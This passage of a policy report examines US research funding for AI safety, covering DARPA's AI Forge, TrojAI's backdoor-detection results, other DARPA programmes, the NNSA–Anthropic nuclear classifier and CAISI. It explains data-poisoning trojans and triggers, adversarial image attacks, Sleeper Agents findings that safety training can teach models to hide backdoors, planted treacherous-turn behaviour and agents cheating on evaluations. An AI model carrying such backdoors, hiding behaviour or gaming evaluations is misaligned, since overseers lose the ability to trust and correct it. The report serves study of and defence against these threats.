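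CAISI has a less definite role. GovSignals lists it among thirteen government sponsors, along with IARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and US Cyber Command, but it has no seat on the Governing Council in Marge's chart. It may also have little time to spare. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a body, now called CAISSI, that has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. DARPA and NSF can choose projects without CAISSI. They will need it more when projects finish, because a government body that tests frontier models is the obvious choice for turning a university's method into a standard test.

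### One proposal, from abstract to demonstration

A computer scientist at a state university might read the challenges and have a promising method for tracing late failures of AI agents, such as the overspending that began with a misread price list.

A professor competes first with her own colleagues, because a university may submit only one abstract per cycle, addressing one challenge. If a colleague has an idea about data poisoning, the university must choose between them. The limit is the same for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of West Florida. This spreads the opportunity widely and keeps the reading manageable, since 129 abstracts of five pages come to 645 pages. But it also means that university administrators make the first selection, and the country's second-best proposal may never reach DARPA because the best came from the same campus. A professor whose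 idea isn't chosen can still join other universities' teams as a co-investigator, on any number of abstracts.

Our computer scientist wins the internal contest and writes her five pages. She separately submits CVs, a cost estimate, a list of existing intellectual property and a signed letter from the university, none of which count towards the page limit. She and her co-investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents, and as principal investigator she must give the project at least 20% of her time throughout. A colleague on an H-1B work visa could be the technical lead but not a co-investigator. Every foreign member of the team, including permanent residents, must file separate forms and identity documents and get approval before taking part in the pitch phase.

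The first cycle capped project budgets at $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. In June, DARPA had spoken of projects costing from $750,000 to "$3M or higher". The reduction may be smaller than it looks, because computing now falls outside the cap and DARPA had not said whether its original range included computing.

If the university adds 55% to direct costs for overhead, about $968,000 of the $1.5 million is left for the research itself. That would pay for a respectable team for a year. Four postdoctoral researchers at $100,000 each and five doctoral students at $75,000 each would take $775,000, leaving about $193,000 for professors' time and travel.

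The separate treatment of computing matters a great deal to a project like hers. Tracing one failure by the halving method took about 400 runs of the agent, so studying 1,000 failures would take 400,000 runs. At an assumed $2 a run, that would cost $800,000, which would be more than half the budget if computing counted toward the cap. Because it doesn't, her computing costs have no fixed ceiling, but she has to give a realistic, justified estimate of them.

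She emails the package to Riverside, which forwards it to the Governing Council. If the council likes the abstract, it invites her to Pitch Day, where she or a co-investigator must present the project, preferably in person and at the university's expense. The council then makes its final choice. If it selects her project, Riverside negotiates the subcontract, and she has twelve months to do the work and demonstrate her results to the council. If the council turns her down, she can revise the idea and resubmit it in a later cycle, about six months on, if it fits a challenge on the current list.

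She should release what she makes under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0. Anyone may then use and alter her software, even in a commercial product, without paying her. This addresses the worry, from Arrow's argument, that publicly funded knowledge might not be shared. But a Chinese laboratory can then use the software as easily as an American one. DARPA evidently accepts this, and is probably right to do so for defensive tools, because wide use exposes their faults. Open release is less attractive for a tool that finds weaknesses in deployed systems, since an attacker could run it too.

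### No place for the national laboratories

AI Forge excludes some likely collaborators. Staff of national laboratories, federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) and university-affiliated research centres (UARCs) may not take part, even as subcontractors. UARCs are research organisations attached to universities that do long-term work for the Defense Department. Johns Hopkins can apply to AI Forge, but it can't bring in its Applied Physics Laboratory, a large UARC and the part of the university that knows most about military systems.

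The exclusion is odd because DARPA, in its June request, asked universities to describe any agreements with UARCs that could supply engineers for research needing frontier-scale computing. A university that stressed such a partnership then found that it could not use the partnership.

DARPA does not appear to have explained the rule, but there is a reasonable case for it. AI Forge is meant to bring new people into national security research, and the laboratories, which already have large federal budgets and experienced proposal writers, might have taken many of the awards. It is also meant to produce open results quickly, which organisations that do much of their work in secret may be less likely to do.

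Unlike AI Forge, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is open to national laboratories. According to UW–Madison, the department announced 278 first-phase awards in July: 168 to universities, 87 to national laboratories, 19 to companies and four to non-profits. One of the Wisconsin projects, on AI models for physics, includes researchers from Argonne National Laboratory and two other universities. An equivalent team would have to drop Argonne to enter AI Forge.

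The laboratories will therefore mostly see AI Forge's results after the projects end. They can download our computer scientist's software and try it on classified systems, which she cannot do. If it fails there, her funding may have run out by then and her students may have moved on. The two sides could avoid some of this by talking during the year, but the programme's named sponsors do not include the Energy Department, which owns most of the national laboratories. Unless officials make their own arrangements, a laboratory and a Project Venture could spend the same year on the same problem.

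### Companies and research on their own products

A sceptic might object that AI Forge lets companies help set the agenda for research on their own products. Companies helped to agree the challenges, have an advisory board, and seem to have a voice in choosing projects. They may also supply the models that teams study. DARPA advertises to companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, and others will use that infrastructure to check the companies' work.

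The Department of War has arranged for eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to provide AI on its classified networks. DARPA has not named the eight companies from the workshop, so outsiders can't tell how much the two groups overlap. A company in both would have an interest in which tests the department comes to require.

The greater danger is that a company would steer the programme away from awkward questions, rather than order a false result. It might argue for tests that its own model passes easily, or delay renewing the credits of a team that had found an embarrassing flaw.

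DARPA could reply that research on frontier models needs cooperation from the companies that have them. Company engineers know where the models fail, and a list drawn up without them might have led universities to work on problems that developers had already solved. The agencies were also at the workshop and had good reason to raise topics the companies would rather not discuss. DARPA and NSF, not the companies, make the final decisions on projects.

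The June list supports this reply. It includes hidden back doors, agents that behave differently when they know they are being tested, and ways to assign blame for a failure without access to the model's internals. Companies trying to protect themselves would probably not have chosen these subjects. The open licence also helps, because a company that dislikes a result cannot buy the software and suppress it.

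The reply is less convincing about what happens after the list is written. Provenance and common robustness benchmarks, two of the subjects that lost their headings in the second list, would help buyers compare companies' products. There is no evidence that companies influenced the change, and a wish for a shorter list would explain it, but the deliberations are private, so outsiders can't check. DARPA could easily settle much of the doubt by naming the companies, publishing rules on conflicts of interest and guaranteeing each team access to models for the full twelve months, whatever the team finds.

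### Whether a year is long enough

DARPA calls the research it wants "foundational", and such work seldom fits into a year. Recruiting takes up much of the year. A professor who wins an award in January may not be able to hire a postdoctoral researcher until spring, and most new doctoral students arrive in the autumn. A doctorate can take five years, so a student takes a risk by choosing a subject with one year of funding.

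The same department also funds longer projects through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that the latest round gave 20 teams an average of $7.5 million each over five years. That is $1.5 million a year, the same as the cap on an AI Forge project. MURI teams usually span several universities, so each researcher gets a smaller share, but their main advantage over a Project Venture is four more years of funding.

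One of these awards funds work close to AI Forge's subject. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year project, led from Rutgers University, to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning so that AI systems draw more reliable conclusions. The team wants to develop a mathematical theory before it tests software on autonomous systems and emergency response. The University of Maryland will receive up to $1.4 million over the five years, nearly as much as an AI Forge team may spend in one year.

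The best argument for the one-year term is that frontier AI changes quickly. Researchers following a five-year plan written in 2021, before ChatGPT, might have spent their last two years on models that nobody used any more. Short projects let DARPA drop a failing idea after spending $1.5 million instead of $7.5 million. Funding five one-year projects for the price of one five-year project may also be a better way to search a field in which nobody knows which method will work. MURI already funds longer projects, so AI Forge does not have to.

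The strength of this defence depends on the challenge. A year is enough to trace the failures of a few AI agents, or to find out whether a known attack still works on a larger model. It may well be enough to show that an idea is hopeless. A year's work is much less likely to produce a sandbox with provable limits on what an agent can do, or a training method that tolerates poisoned data, because each would need new theory and then large-scale engineering. If DARPA judges every project by a demonstration at month twelve, professors will sensibly propose things they can demonstrate by then, and the harder challenges will attract weaker proposals or proposals that address only a small part of the problem.

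A second funding stage would help AI Forge. The Energy Department's first-phase Genesis awards last only nine months, but the department also funds much larger second-phase projects. In October it announced $159 million for 12 of them, an average of about $13 million each, according to MeriTalk. DARPA has announced nothing similar for AI Forge and plans for companies and agencies to take over whatever succeeds. They may do so when a tool is nearly ready to use. But if a year's work has produced a good theorem and a long list of remaining problems, a company has much the same reason to decline as it had before, and the team will be looking for another grant.

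## What earlier DARPA, IARPA and NSF programmes produced

American agencies were funding research on AI Forge's subjects long before AI Forge existed. DARPA began a programme on explanation in 2016 and another on robustness in 2019. IARPA began work on detecting back doors in 2020, and NSF awarded grants for research on safe AI in 2023. Some of this work took years, and the technology changed before it was finished, so the record also bears on whether AI Forge is right to limit its projects to a year.

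### Explainable AI

DARPA launched its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2016, when neural networks mostly classified images or played games. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the agency wanted models that people could understand but that were just as accurate. It also wanted users to learn a system's strengths and weaknesses, predict its behaviour and perhaps correct its mistakes.

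*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists DARPA's three strategies as deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. In deep explanation, researchers alter a neural network so that it learns features people can name. In the interpretable models strategy, they use a more structured kind of model from the start. In model induction, they fit a simpler model to the original network's behaviour without changing the network.

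*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that much of the work explained single decisions after a model had made them. Such a method might highlight the snow in one photograph to explain why the classifier confused a husky with a wolf. A team at the contractor Charles River Analytics went further and built causal graphs of the activations inside image networks, an early attempt at the causal interpretability that DARPA now wants from AI Forge.

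*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), from the same contractor, reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle, which made them hard to explain. An agent that wins a game through a string of accidents that happened to work in training has no sensible strategy to describe. People in the team's studies also formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the AI and were slow to give them up. Causal models allowed rich explanations, but the team struggled to present them. These lessons come from one team and don't measure how much better users did with explanations than without.

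XAI's clearest legacy is a research field. The abbreviation dates from 2004 but became popular among researchers only after DARPA's paper on the programme. Some researchers now want to move beyond XAI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls in its subtitle for "an overdue paradigm shift". The programme's finding about users remains more relevant than its methods, because a chatbot will explain any answer in fluent prose, whether or not the explanation matches what happened inside the model. This gives people more ways to misunderstand the model than a highlighted photograph did.

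### Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in early 2019. The agency wanted defences that worked against several kinds of attack on AI systems, and ways to measure such attacks, according to *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021).

Researchers at the time were most interested in attacks that make tiny changes to an image. A simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results and label the image a stop sign if the total is above zero. If a photograph scores 1.5, an attacker can change every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), always in the direction that lowers the score. Nobody would notice the difference, but the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −0.5, and the classifier no longer labels the image a stop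 sign. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up to a wrong answer in the same way.

Researchers often proposed a defence, tested it against known attacks and then saw somebody break it with a new one. GARD therefore included a common platform for evaluating attacks and defences. Its researchers released Armory, software for running many attacks on a defence under the same conditions, and extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM had started. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) argues that government can be an "honest broker" in such testing because it has no product to sell.

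Such tools can outlast the defences they test, because researchers can add new attacks as they appear. But the measurements do not carry over easily to language models. A small change to an image's pixels should not change the answer, whereas adding the word "not" to a sentence should reverse it. Someone attacking a chatbot may also write whole pages of new text instead of making a small change.

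### TrojAI: looking for hidden triggers

IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme left the fullest record. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) cover the programme from the first meeting with researchers in February 2019 to the last rounds of testing in late 2024. They ran the programme, tested its products or did its research, so their admissions of failure deserve more weight than their praise.

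IARPA uses "Trojan" to mean a back door of the kind that data poisoning can create. For example, an attacker might add a yellow square, the trigger, to some photographs of stop signs and relabel them as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the altered data still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it classifies any stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. TrojAI's testers also used photo filters, phrases and the wall colours of a simulated maze as triggers. In another simulation, a wheeled robot would chase an obstacle it was supposed to avoid whenever other moving objects were on its flanks.

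IARPA assumed that the buyer gets a finished model and never sees its training data. Anyone who downloads a model from the internet is in the same position.

In a typical round, testers at NIST and other government-funded laboratories trained models and put trojans in about half of them. They published some as examples, labelled to show which had trojans, and kept the rest secret. Research teams wrote detectors and uploaded them, and NIST ran each one on secret models, using machines without internet access. The detector had to give the probability that each model contained a trojan. Teams could submit about twice a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Since a team could tune its detector to those scores, the testers held back another set of models to check for overfitting.

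They made 27 of these collections, with 19,264 models in all. Johns Hopkins' Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories worked on the testing. AI Forge's rules would exclude all three, and few university departments would want to replace them, because the work is laborious and earns little academic credit.

The testers also had trouble with scoring. At first they used cross-entropy, which gives a detector a penalty of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the right answer. If a detector is 90% sure that a clean model has a trojan, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. At 99.99% it is 9.2. Teams learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores without finding any more trojans. IARPA later made the area under the curve (AUC) its main measure. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen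 model with a trojan higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### What the detectors achieved

One group of methods, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley calculated simple statistics, such as averages and extremes, and trained a classifier to recognise the pattern that trojans leave. The classifier's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, language tasks and simulated agents, but only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on another malware task. The method needed little compute and classified all the models in one round in nine minutes. But its accuracy fell as models grew, because a larger network can spread a back door thinly over many weights.

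Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour, searching for the smallest patch that makes the network classify any picture as, say, a speed limit sign. In a clean model the patch may have to cover much of the picture, while in one with a trojan a small square may be enough. Reese and colleagues call this "arguably the most successful approach", though it needs far more computing.

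Both methods raised false alarms, partly because clean models had weaknesses that look like trojans, which the testers called natural trojans. The snow in the wolf photographs created one such weakness. Nobody planted it, but anyone can exploit it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. Finding a natural trojan may help a user, since the flaw is dangerous whoever caused it, but it complicates the work of an investigator trying to tell whether an enemy tampered with the model.

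False alarms would matter more in practice than they did in the competition. Suppose a detector catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If half of all models have trojans, as in most rounds, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a trojan, it will flag about 50 clean models for every one that has a trojan. So even a good detector, with an AUC of 0.95 or 0.99, could raise too many false alarms for an agency to use it on everything it downloads.

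TrojAI reached large language models late. Its teams could begin only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the first language-model round came in April 2024. Four teams scored a perfect 1.0, but on a secret set of 12 models. If half had trojans, a detector that guessed would rank all six above the clean models about once in 924 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the scores. But the task was fairly easy, because the triggers were fixed phrases that worked more than 95% of the time, and the testers had made the models by fine-tuning, which leaves clearer traces than training from scratch.

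Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute then tested the four winning detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst detector fell to roughly the level of guessing. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, although the second test set also had only 12 models. A similar test on an earlier round, with smaller language models, had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

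Another experiment used interpretability directly. The testers looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separated inputs that set off the trojan from inputs that did not. The median AUC was 0.993. However, they needed examples of the trigger to find that direction, and a defender who had those would already know most of what they were trying to find out.

### Removing a trojan

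In its second phase IARPA also asked teams to repair models. The testers scored a repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (*A* − *A*′)/*A* × *C*′/*C*

Here *A* and *A*′ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and *C* and *C*′ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A team scores zero if it destroys the model or leaves the trojan intact. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1.

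The best result Reese and colleagues describe for image classifiers came from a method, developed at the research institute SRI International, that corrects the network's activations as it runs. They give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. Language models were much harder. On the December 2024 leaderboard, the top entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. NIST's own example submission, a template to help teams package their software, scored 0.45. One team reduced the attack's success rate to about 41%, but its models then scored 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would score on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

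Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain it is gone. They describe large language models as "a security crisis" and write that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The four perfect scores came from teams looking for fixed phrases in small models. But an attacker can also use an idea as a trigger, such as any mention of computer science, which leaves no particular string of words to find.

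The testers also tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. No simulated agent learned to do this on its own, even when the rewards favoured it, but the testers could easily plant similar behaviour by data poisoning. The agents and their worlds were very simple, so the agents' failure to learn the behaviour is weak evidence about more capable systems.

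Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's public datasets have become standard benchmarks for research on back doors, but admit that they had hoped for more outside participation. They don't name any agency that now screens its models with a TrojAI detector.

### NSF's joint venture with philanthropy

NSF, by contrast, shared the cost with private donors. In February 2023 it issued *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a joint call for proposals with Good Ventures, a private foundation, and Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The whole call was worth $20 million and took a year to negotiate, according to the forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*.

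NSF's argument was similar to later ones about a gap between scaling and security. NSF wrote that safety "requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability". Systems must also withstand extreme events, and somebody must monitor them for unsafe behaviour. In the first year, 11 projects shared $10.9 million (about $1 million each), according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, which won one of the awards.

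The second and last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF now lists the programme as archived. The agency does not appear to have explained why it ended the programme or published an overall account of the results. Two years later, NSF returned to the field with AI Forge, this time partnering with a military research agency instead of a foundation worried about catastrophic risk. Some professors could probably propose much the same project to both programmes, with a different justification for each.

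### What survived the arrival of language models

IARPA first presented TrojAI to researchers in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots. In the programme's first years, teams worked mostly on image classifiers and small language models, and much of what they built was specific to those. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, so teams had to do a good deal of new work each time they switched domains.

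Meanwhile, companies began to study the problem in their own models. Reese and colleagues single out the Anthropic-led *Sleeper Agents* experiments as especially worrying. Standard safety training failed to remove back doors from language models, and one form of it sometimes taught the models to hide the behaviour better. TrojAI's first round on repairing language models came months later.

Still, IARPA started when research on back doors was new and few companies had a commercial reason to care. That early start is a better argument for public money than the detectors' scores. Government can pay for work on a threat before there is a market for the defence, though it has to accept that some of the work will be out of date by the time one exists.

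TrojAI's lasting products were its testing system and the people who knew how to use it. When LLaMA appeared, NIST already had secure machines, rules and experienced teams, and needed only new models to test. IARPA had kept its teams for years and changed the task every few months, which suggests an alternative to the way DARPA chose to handle fast change in AI Forge, where both challenges and teams can change with every cycle. TrojAI still wasn't quick, since 14 months passed between LLaMA's release and the first round on it. But a programme of separate one-year projects would have had to build much of this infrastructure and experience from nothing.

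### AI Quantified

DARPA opened its AI Quantified programme to proposals in June 2024. It objected that developers ordinarily test AI systems with quizzes, as if the systems were people. A person who can answer a question can usually still answer it when it is reworded, but DARPA (2024) pointed out that even a slight rewording may get a completely different answer from a chatbot.

Testing every wording of a question is impractical. If five phrases each have ten reasonable alternatives, the question has 100,000 versions. DARPA wants mathematical guarantees about when a system will or will not show a capability, though it describes their possibility as a hypothesis. According to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, one group of researchers works on the theory and another tests it on real models. The software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes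 Settings* (2025) that it leads the testing under a $3.7 million contract.

Under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* notice, listed on HigherGov, researchers are to assess models without access to their internals. AIQ should therefore depend less than TrojAI on companies releasing their weights. The lack of access also makes guarantees harder to get, because a finite set of answers can't by itself rule out a strange answer to the next question. The researchers will have to make an assumption about how models generalise, and the strength of any guarantee will depend on how sound that assumption is.

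### SABER

SABER, which began taking proposals in March 2025, studies attacks on AI in battlefield vehicles and aircraft. It addresses a weakness in academic practice more than in commercial practice. Most demonstrations of such attacks have taken place in laboratories, where, as DARPA puts it, researchers have "complete control over the data" and can see inside the model. An enemy has neither advantage, and may have to attach a printed pattern to a lorry and rely on a moving drone seeing it at the right angle.

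DARPA wants a red team that has the tools to attack its own side's systems in realistic conditions and find their faults. The team's methods include data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

SABER leaves out language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answers a prospective bidder's question about them by stating that the programme focuses on discriminative AI, meaning systems that classify or detect things. Frontier developers test chatbots intensively but have little reason to attack a drone's target recognition, so SABER probably fills a gap. The programme could become outdated quickly if the armed forces start to steer drones with language models. But military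 equipment stays in service for decades, and somebody will need to know how to attack the older systems long after companies have lost interest in them.

### CLARA

DARPA opened CLARA, the newest of the three, on 10 February 2026 and planned to start work on 22 June. The programme combines machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with automated reasoning, which applies explicit rules and can prove that a conclusion follows from them. An AI pilot for a ship might use a neural network to recognise other vessels and logical rules to decide which one gives way, so that an officer could read the steps that led to the decision.

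Granted AI, a directory of research grants, describes the CLARA call as a criticism of companies that tack automated reasoning onto large language models. DARPA wants the two integrated from the start, so that engineers can build large systems from components they have already checked. Federally funded research centres can take part in CLARA under special instructions, but not in AI Forge.

Logic doesn't remove the uncertainty in the neural network's observations. If the ship's decision depends on three observations, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three will be right only 86% of the time, even if the reasoning is flawless. CLARA's researchers will have to carry these probabilities through the proof for it to be of much use at sea.

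DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on logical proofs and vetted building blocks. One bidder asked whether the proofs would be enough to show that people could understand the system, or whether teams should plan studies with human participants. DARPA replied that it did not expect research teams, other than the independent evaluators, to plan for the ethics reviews that such studies require. Because people confidently misunderstood the systems in the earlier XAI programme, the evaluators would do well to test whether officers understand the proofs.

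## The US national laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Some AI safety questions are hard to answer without classified information. For example, a tester checking whether a chatbot could help somebody build a nuclear weapon must be able to recognise a correct answer, and most people with that expertise work for the government or its contractors. Many of them work at the national laboratories, which AI Forge excludes. Frontier developers instead reach these experts through direct agreements with federal agencies.

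### What the laboratories can offer

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain American nuclear weapons. They have records of past designs and tests, staff with security clearances, and computers approved for classified data. A university could hire physicists with the same training but could not give them those records. Other scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories study defences against chemical and biological weapons.

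Companies also have a legal problem because, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from published physics. A developer that questioned its own model thoroughly enough about weapons design might create secrets it had no right to hold. It would also struggle to know when it had done so, since people who have never seen the real designs can find it hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In a press release quoted by Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic made a milder version of this point, calling the assessment of nuclear risks "challenging for a private company acting alone".

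The case for using the laboratories is strongest for nuclear weapons, because they have less of an advantage in other fields. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in published journals, and developers can hire virologists. For interpretability research, the laboratories can offer powerful computers but no secret knowledge. They can also run tests without a commercial interest in the results, as Sandia did when it helped test back-door detectors for TrojAI, but other public bodies can do the same.

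### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. In August 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic announced a tool that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons.

According to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested Anthropic's Claude models in a Top Secret section of Amazon's cloud, which the Energy Department already used. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming the models there, trying to get dangerous help from them. In this secure environment, they could ask secret questions and judge the answers without sending either to Anthropic's ordinary servers.

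Testing alone would have been of limited use to Anthropic, because its engineers could not see classified evidence of what had gone wrong. The NNSA therefore drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it. They turned it into a classifier, a separate program that labels conversations as they happen.

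Anthropic then needed conversations to test the classifier on, but did not want to use its users'. It made up more than 300 prompts instead, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly.

The agency could do this without explaining its verdicts. Each yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so 300 of them carry at most 300 bits, equal to about 38 characters of ordinary computer text, which is far too little to describe a weapon. But officials still have to be careful, because someone who chooses the questions well can learn a lot from a few answers. For example, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find a whole number between one and a million. An official who checks prompts one at a time, without comparing them, might not notice that someone is using this method.

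The classifier was right 96% of the time in testing, which on 300 prompts means about 12 mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on their kind. Suppose half the prompts were dangerous. If all 12 mistakes were dangerous prompts that the classifier passed, it caught 92% of the dangerous prompts and flagged no harmless ones. If all 12 were false alarms, it caught every dangerous prompt but flagged 8% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if students and doctors asked 100,000 harmless nuclear questions in a day, it would flag 8,000 of them.

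Invented prompts may also be easier to judge than real ones, since someone who wants a weapon will hide that purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from a would-be bomb maker. Anthropic first used the classifier on a limited share of conversations. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says early data suggest the classifier works well on real conversations, but this is the developer's judgement of its own product.

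There is good reason to doubt that the classifier has prevented a catastrophe. The basic science is 80 years old, as Briefly's summary points out, and North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. The hardest part for most would-be builders is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply. Building the classifier may still have been justified, because the project seems to have been small and the harm from a nuclear weapon would be enormous.

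The collaboration also complicates the usual argument for public funding. Anthropic had its own reasons to want the classifier and could afford to build it, but it lacked knowledge that only the state had. Officials' time and a carefully written list helped in a way that a research grant would not have. Anthropic has promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers can build similar classifiers with the NNSA. If they do, the public contribution will have benefits well beyond one company, as Nelson's argument requires.

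### What CAISI does

CAISI, called CAISSI since September, is meant to save developers from having to find the right Washington office for each kind of risk. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research on the security of commercial AI. It leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, a limit that became important in June 2026.

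NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and those had to change to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI plan. Government evaluators can test models before and after release, and can do some of the work in classified environments. Executive Gov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, including some of unreleased models.

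Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a criminal might get around the refusal or steal the model. Testers who see only refusals can judge the safeguards, but not how much damage the model could do without them. Few outsiders get access to these versions, so this access is probably the most valuable part of the agreements.

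CAISI turns to other agencies for expertise it lacks. While it was still the AI Safety Institute, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce with experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. If a developer brought in a new model, Energy Department scientists could test its knowledge of nuclear weapons, biologists from the health institutes could ask it about viruses, and NSA staff could see whether it can break into a network. The developer would have one agreement instead of three, and the agencies could share their findings.

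The centre has to do all this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a reprint of the Associated Press story. If each employee costs $250,000, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and no computing. Alternatively, it would pay for fewer than seven AI Forge projects at that programme's first-cycle limit.

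Leadership has been unstable too. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since then.

CAISI has published far less than it has tested. The latest items on its web page include an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and a blog post on agents that cheat in evaluations. An agent might look up the answer online instead of solving the problem, which would make it seem more capable than it is. In August, according to the AP, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely particular systems performed. It has since helped write the October guidance on AI incidents, so it still gives general advice.

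CAISI needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, which gives it a reason to be discreet about American models. A company whose unreleased model did badly might not offer the next one if the results became public. CAISI does not face this problem with Chinese models that anyone can download. Its discretion may be a sensible trade-off, because a private warning can still lead a company to fix a fault. But it prevents universities and smaller companies from building on most of what CAISI learns, so the results have little of the wider benefit that economists cited when arguing for public research.

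### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Part of it covers defending computer networks. The section on frontier models instructs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to complete two tasks within 60 days.

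The first task is to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The second task is to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating company could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. These partners might include power grid operators, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals get access to the model.

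The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before *public* release, which could come much later. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days, and calls the change a compromise between the administration's national security officials and its opponents of regulation. Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests, but it is much too short for research into why a model behaves as it does.

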